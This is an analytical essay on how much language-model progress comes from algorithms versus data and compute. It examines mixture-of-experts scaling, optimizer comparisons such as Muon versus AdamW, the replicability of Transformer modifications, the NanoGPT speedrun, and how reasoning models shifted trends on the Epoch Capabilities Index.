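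Early evidence suggested that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrinks as models grow. In 2022 Clark and colleagues found that dense models would overtake them beyond a certain size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, traced this result to two restrictions. Clark's team had trained all their models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger ones, and had made each expert as large as the layer it replaced.

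When Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training text and used smaller experts, the trend reversed. They estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the advantage passes 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP. Their largest models had 3.7 billion parameters, only a small fraction of them active on any token, so the 40× figure is another long extrapolation. It also warrants caution because their formula has a loss floor of 0.47, whereas the other studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite put the floor between 1.68 and 2.01.

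Later work by some of the same researchers points to smaller savings. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained more than 280 models for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* and also found that the advantage grows with scale and with the number of experts. But in their example at 10^20 FLOP, the saving is 40%, or a gain of about 1.7×. They used full-sized experts, which may explain part of the difference from 20×.

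The most convincing result comes from the Chinese company Ant Group, because its researchers tested their formula at a larger scale than the runs they fitted it to. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the compute advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones, mostly using runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The formula predicted an advantage of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute, though it needed memory for almost three times as many parameters.

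*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report from the same company's Ling team, gives an average gain of about 3× between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and this gain also rises with compute. The size of the gain differs by a factor of ten or more across the four sets of experiments, but it increases with compute in all of them.

Theory is less clear. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), loss falls with the number of active parameters at the same rate as in a dense network, and under some conditions adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. In that case, a developer might have to keep adding experts to keep widening the gap with dense networks.

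Replacing the 2× in Gundlach and colleagues' total with Tian and colleagues' 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×, about half of what the 2024 study implied. But the best mixture-of-experts recipes mostly came after 2023, so they can't have contributed much to progress before then. They matter more for the years since, and they show that at least one invention after the Transformer has become more valuable with scale.

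Some recent changes seem to help models of every size about equally. One example is Canon layers, small additions to a Transformer that mix information between neighbouring tokens. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters and Canon layers reached a standard model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens, a gain of roughly 1.4×. The saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

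### Old recipes on new data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so their experiments can't measure the gains from better text. In September 2026, Patel and Han varied both the text and the model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of old and new recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

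At the largest budget, switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7× as much compute, or about 1.24× a year. Better data gave a larger gain of 12×, or about 1.5× a year. Together they gave about 15× over the whole period, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× expected if the two gains multiplied.

These gains are much smaller than the 2024 study's 3× a year. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, mainly that many improvements may help only in larger models or with longer passages of text. They also didn't test better tokenizers, text written by AI models or text commissioned from experts, and their figures depend on the recipes and collections they picked.

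How datasets rank also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which drew on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and medical papers, scored much worse on Patel and Han's benchmarks than models trained on OpenWebText, a smaller collection from 2019. Patents are little help with the everyday English in those benchmarks, and a test of medical knowledge might have ranked the two collections differently.

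The 12× gain might also shrink in larger models. A small model can absorb only a little, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, but a large model can learn from text that would be wasted on a small one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Some evidence on data comes from larger runs. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, compared web collections at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They put the gain from their own collection, DCLM, at 10×, although most of the common collections were within a factor of three of one another. So careful selection can still bring a large gain at a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget, but switching collections typically brings much less.

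Patel and Han think model research was still important, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models, clusters and passages of text grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research has gone into preventing this. Comparing small models shows almost none of this benefit, because they rarely have these problems.

Figures collected by a commenter on Byrnes's essay fit this view. Large training runs reported between 2019 and 2025 used roughly 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no clear upward trend, while the number of chips per run grew from one to tens of thousands. Engineers had to keep improving their methods just to stop larger clusters from wasting a larger share of their capacity.

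The two sets of experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Gundlach and colleagues start from the LSTM and measure loss on fixed text, which better training data lowers only a little. Patel and Han start after the Transformer arrived and measure test scores, which better data can raise a lot. Both find that later changes to the Transformer bring modest savings in small models. Together, the results suggest that the Transformer and larger runs drove much of the progress in predicting text, and that data became more important once the Transformer was in place and developers cared mainly about test scores.

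### The case for data and its critics

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued before Patel and Han's experiment that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge compared Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are almost the same, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions close to what the benchmarks test.

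Spending also suggests that data matters a lot. According to Ho's essay, the data-labelling company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Millidge also proposed testing whether data or recipes matter more by trying old and new recipes with both old and new data, and expected data to matter more. Patel and Han ran a small version of that test, in which newer data contributed about three times as much as newer recipes.

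Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Distillation can also make the compute savings look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, with about 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, and the usual accounting leaves out that compute. A lab can't use distillation to reach a new level of capability unless it already has a stronger model to distill.

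What counts as data isn't always clear, either. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that better algorithms produce better synthetic text, and that a set of reinforcement learning problems is useless until someone invents a way to train on it. It may therefore be impossible to separate the contributions of data and algorithms to the newest models' gains. Millidge, too, sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, including DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and the Muon optimizer.

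### Have there been many new algorithms?

Byrnes argues that, apart from the Transformer and the discovery of good settings for it, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have probably been worth less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. Byrnes allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.5× for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for things they left out. Other advances go in separate categories, depending on whether they make long passages of text practical, suit the software to particular chips, improve the data, or give models new abilities, as reinforcement learning does.

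As a rough check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. For about $73, it can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, whereas GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show the theory is possible but don't test it. Byrnes also acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

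One commenter counted more than 40 recent innovations, compared with the six that Gundlach and colleagues had tested, and estimated that Muon alone is worth about 2×. A co-author replied that the paper covers only the years up to mid-2023, so most of those innovations fall outside its scope. Byrnes then raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10×, which shows how loosely the evidence constrains it.

The same commenter's other example was DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021. It matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in the published description of Gopher obviously explains this, so DeepMind may have had better unpublished methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, but outsiders can't check without Gopher's data.

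Another objection is that Byrnes defines learning algorithms too narrowly. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it, so its benefit can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. That gain could be large on tests of mathematics or programming, which would put the total since 2018 well above 10×. Byrnes doesn't dispute that such methods matter, only that they explain the older estimates, which were based on how well models predict text.

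### What would happen if training runs stopped growing

These explanations lead to different forecasts of progress if developers can no longer increase training compute. If most past gains came from a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale, progress would slow sharply. Forethought illustrates this with the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155× if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

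Even that is too optimistic as a guide to the future, because most of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer, which can happen only once. In the revised decomposition, all later improvements together gave about 10× at 2023 compute, or about 46% a year over the six years from 2017. More than half of that 10× gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from correcting Kaplan's rule.

If better data is the main source, progress could continue for as long as developers can find or create better text and problems. Patel and Han's experiment comes close to testing this directly, since they held the compute for each model fixed and still found that data brought an improvement of about 50% a year. A real halt in compute growth might reduce that rate, because the large models that developers often use to write or select text for smaller ones would stop growing too. Supplies of data may also run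 short, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow accelerating progress without stopping it.

If training runs stopped getting larger, the work that makes larger runs possible would lose most of its value. Inventions that help equally at every scale would be least affected, but public experiments have found few that give large gains.

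History may also understate what researchers could find at a fixed but very large scale. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new algorithms useful. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is a likely example, because a model has to solve some problems before there are any successes to reward, and a model the size of GPT-2 would rarely have solved any. If training runs stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP, researchers might still have many methods left to discover that were useless at 10^20. No experiment has yet measured how the benefits of this kind of reinforcement learning change with scale as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for loss.

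Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. Over a longer period, though, scale seems to have mattered most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares the scores of Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 on a knowledge test, and estimates that larger scale contributed more than the whole difference between them. In its estimates, the other factors partly offset one another and had a negative net effect. Better methods mattered most for small models, which came to match much larger ones. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so its comparison with Llama 2 misses much of the progress Ho had in mind.

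A halt would therefore probably slow progress substantially but not end it. The public experiments suggest gains of perhaps 1.3× to 1.6× a year at fixed compute, before counting reinforcement learning, compared with the several-fold gains researchers infer from released models.

This matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought notes that one proposed treaty would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research, partly because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer than they assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

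Unpublished work could overturn the lower range. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency gains were about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes engineering that merely keeps larger clusters running well, but outsiders can't check. A frontier lab could settle much of the question by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with its own recipes and data at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. If recipes alone were worth 100× over six years at that scale, Byrnes's 10× would be far too low. If they were still worth only 3.7×, any advantage from the labs' unpublished work would have to come mostly from their data and post-training.

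## Whether published improvements add up and survive at larger scale

If ten papers each report a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3×, and the gains multiply, a developer who adopts all ten needs about a fourteenth of the compute for the same performance. Real recipes have improved much less than such calculations suggest. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of changes to public model recipes produced a compute-equivalent gain of only 3.7×.

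Multiplying published gains together can overstate the total for several reasons. Two changes may fix the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place. Researchers may tune a new method carefully but leave the old one at its default settings. They also publish successes more often than failures, so lucky results are overrepresented. A gain in a small model may also shrink in a large one. These errors compound when the gains are multiplied. If each of the ten gains is really 1.1×, the total is 2.6×.

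### Gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the gains from different improvements overlap in a small modern Transformer. Their Modern Transformer differs from their Retro version in four components. Multiplying the ablation results for those components predicts that the Modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. When they trained the Retro version itself, the Modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient.

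For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted improvement of 21.7×, but the measured improvement was 7.9×. That prediction is too high by a factor of about 2.7, as was the prediction for the four components alone, so those four account for nearly all of the shortfall over the whole path.

They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine. Similarly, reverting one component of a modern Transformer can do more damage than the component's share of the progress would suggest. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. When estimated from individual training curves instead of the fitted scaling lines, the combined effect of the four changes is 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

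Patel and Han's data and model recipe improvements also gave a smaller gain together than their separate gains multiplied, about 15× instead of 44×. They still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across their 49 combinations.

Both findings can be right. A formula that fits the whole grid well can still overestimate the gain from combining the newest recipe with the newest data, and the grid has only one trained model per combination. How the gains were calculated may also matter. The 2025 pair needs only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the 2019 pair at 10^19, and if either gain is weaker in smaller runs, the joint gain will be less than the product of the separate gains.

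### Retesting changes to the Transformer

A change may also fail when someone tries it in different code. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) put more than 40 published modifications into one codebase and trained models of about 220 million parameters. Most did not help. The researchers suspected that many had worked only in the setting where their inventors tried them.

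Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues ran a similar test at the Chinese company Tencent, described in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline), each in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. On the average of 12 benchmarks, six modifications seemed better than the baseline, seven were indistinguishable from it and six were worse.

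With 19 tests, one or two changes can look good by luck. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the change did nothing) by the number of tests. Only two improvements remained statistically significant. Softpick, which lets the attention step ignore some tokens completely, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization steps, raised it by 0.7 points, but all three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with it failed.

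Even Softpick's success is less certain than it looks, because the correction relied on an estimate of random variation from only three baseline runs. A test that allows for the small number of runs gives Softpick a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some improvements may also overlap. QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers entering the attention step within a steady range, added 0.5 points and another change, Selective Attention, added 0.4. A model with both gained only 0.2, though differences this small are close to the noise.

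Zhao and colleagues' test may have been too strict, since they did not tune the settings for each modification and a new design may need different ones. One of the worst results, a loss of 6 points, came from a version of AttnRes, a way of connecting layers that the team behind the Chinese model Kimi proposed. AttnRes presumably worked better in that team's own models. The Tencent experiment is good evidence that developers can't expect a gain from adding most published changes to an existing recipe, but weaker evidence that the ideas are worthless.

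### Optimizers and the untuned baseline

A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, many of which had claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2×. Earlier researchers had often tested new optimizers against AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double efficiency without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

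The team tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They compared models only at the end of training, because an optimizer that leads halfway through can fall behind as the learning rate drops. No alternative beat AdamW by more than 1.4×, and the advantage of the best ones shrank from 1.3× to 1.4× at about 0.1 billion parameters to only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, the advantage no longer showed up in benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0 for the Muon optimizer and 67.2 for AdamW.

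A more recent example is a refinement to Muon itself, which changes how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. When both versions used the same settings, the refinement seemed to save 1.52× in compute. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tuned each version, and the saving fell to 1.03×. The small remaining advantage was real, though, and it grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger. The largest model had only 15 million active parameters, so nobody knows whether that growth continues.

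### Muon in larger models

Muon matters more than most optimizers because developers have used it in some very large models. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and reshapes each update to change the layer by a similar amount in every direction, instead of mostly in a few. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that earlier work found Muon twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Wen and colleagues point out that the tests behind this claim used only about 20 tokens of text per parameter. With eight times as much text, other new optimizers overtook Muon.

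When they extended their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters, Muon came out slightly worse than AdamW. But the Kimi team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek used Muon for DeepSeek-V4, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Developers had good reason to check that Muon helped in such expensive training runs, though their adoption of it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

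Muon may help large runs in a way that doesn't show up in small tests. Big clusters work best when the model processes a lot of text, called a batch, before each update. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW becomes unstable and gains less and less as batches grow, while Muon performs better with large batches. Its largest test used Muon to train a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens, with batches twice as large as the AdamW baseline's. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, even if the total number of operations is the same.

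Scaling up may also require changes to the method. Muon approximates its reshaping step. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* suggests that the approximation used in early small experiments stays accurate enough for most layers of much larger models, but perhaps not for the deepest ones. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate approximation. A developer who scaled up the early code unchanged might wrongly conclude that Muon itself had stopped working.

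Other 2026 results differ partly because some researchers measured compute and others measured training time. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a new variant. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared training times for small models and found AdamW faster on language, because Muon's own calculations took up over half the training time. Wen and colleagues say a better implementation can reduce that share to under 10%.

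Muon's advantage persisted at larger sizes in one set of experiments on Transformers that generate images or similar data rather than text. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon beat AdamW after the same number of training steps at every size from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But each step took longer with Muon, and AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner.

Post-training can reverse the ranking of Muon and AdamW. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models had trained on enough text, those trained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter. If this holds for frontier models, which are trained on a great deal of text, a lower pre-training loss with Muon might not produce a better finished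 model.

For language models, a saving of 1.1× to 1.5× in pre-training compute seems more likely than 2×. The practical benefit on a large cluster could be greater, but the published comparisons don't establish how much greater.

### A contest in which small gains did accumulate

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point, a copy of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. The record was 86 seconds in March 2026, and djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported 81.2 seconds in May. By June it was 77.3 seconds (Wang, 2026), about 35 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

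METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March, for a total speed-up of 31×, or an average of less than 5% per record. These gains can be multiplied together because each entry has to beat a program that already contains the earlier improvements, so its measured gain excludes any overlap with them. Multiplying gains from separate papers is rarely this reliable, since each team picks its own baseline.

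The weak starting point also helped. Contestants made the program 15 times faster in the first eight months, largely by adding methods researchers already knew, but only about 2.3 times faster in the next 17 months. METR attributes 6.7× of the speed-up to ideas contestants imported directly, 3.0× to ideas they adapted and 1.6× to ideas they invented. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, contributed about 21× of the 31×.

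In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used Anthropic's Claude to assign each record to one category. Changes to the architecture, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, contributed the most, ahead of optimizers and faster software. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Other speed gains contributed only about 1.1×, partly because the first program was already well optimized. METR found that the emphasis shifted over time from architecture to attention and dividing work between chips, and then to optimizers and low-level code.

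The contest also has a medium track, with a model of about 350 million parameters. Most of the progress there came from adopting the small track's improvements essentially all at once, so Gundlach couldn't tell how much each category contributed. The total gains look similar in both tracks and in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger in the smaller models. This is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

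Some improvements have been used outside the contest. Muon first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it in the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy merged many of the contest's changes into the low-cost nanochat project (Willison, 2026).

Gundlach estimates that algorithms at this scale improved by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the 1.58× that the LSTM and Transformer experiments imply for an earlier period. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because for 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the speedrun implies a total improvement of 6.8× and the experiments only 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that contestants tailored some changes too closely to the contest and the experiments left out some real improvements.

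The record list also leaves out failures. djdumpling's entry saved 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that made about 10,000 runs on a related track, where the goal is to use fewer training steps. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. Readers who see only the winning run have little idea how many chances there were for a lucky result.

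### How small experiments mislead

A developer who tests changes only at small scale may adopt one that stops helping at larger scale, or reject one that would have helped. Suppose a change makes training 1.3× as compute-efficient at 10^18 FLOP, but this factor shrinks by 5% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP the factor is 0.86, so the change wastes compute. Another change might start at 0.9, which makes it look harmful, but grow by 20% with each tenfold increase and reach 3.9 at 10^26 FLOP.

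Labs try to identify improvements that fade with scale before they start a large training run. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) summarizes a 2025 video in which Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5, discussed the project. The team started from the known GPT-4 setup, added changes one at a time and checked that each kept helping as the runs grew. They did this because promising results in small experiments often disappear or reverse at large scale, according to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

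Some of these checks were "very large de-risking runs", according to a transcript excerpt quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Even so, the team was surprised by how differently the parts of its work scaled, as Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* notes.

Data filtering is a disputed example of a gain that fades as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text worked better than all five filtered versions, provided the model trained on it enough times.

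The strictest filter kept about 2% of the sample, or 14 million tokens, so a model had to be trained on the same few pages many times. Larger models could learn something from the pages the filters removed. They even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text could start to beat training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of a 10^26-FLOP run, and their largest samples had only 10 billion tokens. They also judged models mainly by loss, but some filters may improve benchmark scores without lowering loss on good text.

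Filtering still helps when there is plenty of text to choose from. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens, and models trained on filtered text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection of the same size. The two results are compatible because the filter didn't leave these models short of text. A filter's value therefore depends on whether compute or text is scarcer.

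Good ideas that fail a small test are harder to notice, because researchers rarely retry them with a thousand times more compute. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, a developer who tested only the smallest model would have rejected the unfiltered text that was best for the larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may make small models worse but large ones better. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, so a single small test can miss much of it. Forethought argues that larger experiments make such ideas easier to recognize, because a gain that keeps growing eventually becomes too big for poor tuning to hide.

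### Tests for a claim before it enters a forecast

The baseline is the first thing to check. It should be a current recipe, tuned as thoroughly as the new method, that includes the improvements the forecast already counts. Otherwise the forecast may count the same gain twice.

The improvement should also be larger than the variation between repeated runs, after allowing for how many ideas the researchers tried. Three runs are a bare minimum, as the doubt about Softpick shows, and a result is much more convincing when a separate team reproduces it with different code.

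Testing an improvement at several model sizes can show whether its gain grows or shrinks with scale. The best evidence is a correct prediction of a larger run's results, like the one Ant Group's researchers made for mixture-of-experts models. The tests should include models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because many developers now train models that way.

Finally, the gain should survive in the finished model. Sigmoid Attention, one of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested, raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. A forecast of what labs can build should also count training time and money, because a method that saves operations can still slow down training.

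Few published claims pass all these tests, so a forecaster has to discount the rest. If three of the ten claims of 1.3× hold up, and each keeps half of its gain on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain is about 1.5× instead of 14×. These proportions are guesses, though the Tencent team found a success rate lower than three in ten.

Unpublished results could justify a much smaller discount. A lab that tests each change on top of its current recipe, at several scales, can multiply the gains together, as the speedrun contestants do. If the 1.2× multipliers that Amodei says labs often find come from tests like these, ten of them would combine to about 6×.

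## When an improvement produces a jump in capability

A lab that has found ten improvements of 1.2× can release them one at a time or all in the same model. On a chart of capability over time, releasing them separately looks like ordinary progress, while releasing them together looks like a jump, meaning a score well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. A jump is a one-time gain, unlike a steeper trend, which keeps pulling further away from the old one. The two are very hard to tell apart when only one or two new models are above the old trend line.

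### The trend a jump has to beat

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful measure of capability because it combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the models that had the highest score at release. The top score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

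The date of the change is less certain than those two lines suggest. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, found that the best fit was a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Growth in METR's time horizon, the other main measure of general progress, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The newest scores are above the September trend. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, at the edge of what ordinary scatter would produce. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, so a fluke in testing one model is unlikely to explain the high score.

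Part of the autumn's rise made up for a slow summer. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model in Epoch AI's data beat it before September, by which time the trend line had reached 165. Scores also shift slightly because Epoch AI recalculates the scale as it adds models and tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in the earlier analysis and 153.06 in September. Such a change could account for about a point of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

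### What a tenfold gain is worth

To see which improvements could cause a jump, one has to convert compute-equivalent gains into points on the index. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress adds between threefold and tenfold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold to 40-fold a year while the index rises 14 points, and the value of a tenfold gain is

14 / log₁₀(12) ≈ 13 points, or 14 / log₁₀(40) ≈ 9 points.

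A 1.2× improvement therefore adds at most 1 point, which is less than a month of progress and too small to see on the chart. A doubling adds about 3 or 4 points. Fable 5.2's 6 extra points correspond to a 3× to 5× gain beyond what the trend already included.

The scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built in 2025 provides a rough check. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on that scale, and GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. Those models are 12.4 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold gain is worth about 8.5 ECI points, or 6 to 10 depending on which model family the estimate uses.

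The weakest assumption is that compute grew fourfold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, although it scored far higher. IT之家 reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. If frontier training compute had not grown, a tenfold gain would be worth 14 points if software improved tenfold a year and 29 points if it improved threefold.

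The conversion also treats every source of effective compute as interchangeable, although some improvements raise scores on only a few kinds of test. A point near 170 doesn't necessarily represent as much ability as a point near 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model behind the index. The 9-to-13-point figure is good enough to tell a trivial improvement from a large one, but not to forecast a particular model's score.

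### The reasoning models

The clearest recent jump came from reasoning models. To make one, a developer trains a pre-trained model on examples of worked reasoning. The model then gets problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass tests. It writes many attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The finished model works through a problem at length before it answers.

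OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024. The trend line for non-reasoning models was then at 134.3, with a 90% interval reaching about 139, so o1 was well over a year ahead of the old trend. Between o1 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by about 13 points a year instead of returning to the earlier 6, so the new method brought both a jump and a steeper trend. This may be because labs began with very little reinforcement learning and kept adding more. If so, the steeper trend could end once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, though there is no sign of this in scores up to June 2026.

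Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

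Ho and Berg had to guess which plain model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Ho and Berg's curve also doesn't account for other improvements in pre-training. The later GPT models were trained with better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates the gain from reasoning.

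The ECI allows a cruder comparison over many more tests. The last column applies the conversion of 9 to 13 points per tenfold gain.

| Plain model and reasoning model | ECI scores | Difference | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024), o1 | 129.4, 142.7 | 13.3 | 11×–33× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3, 141.8 | 7.5 | 4×–7× |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 3×–6× |
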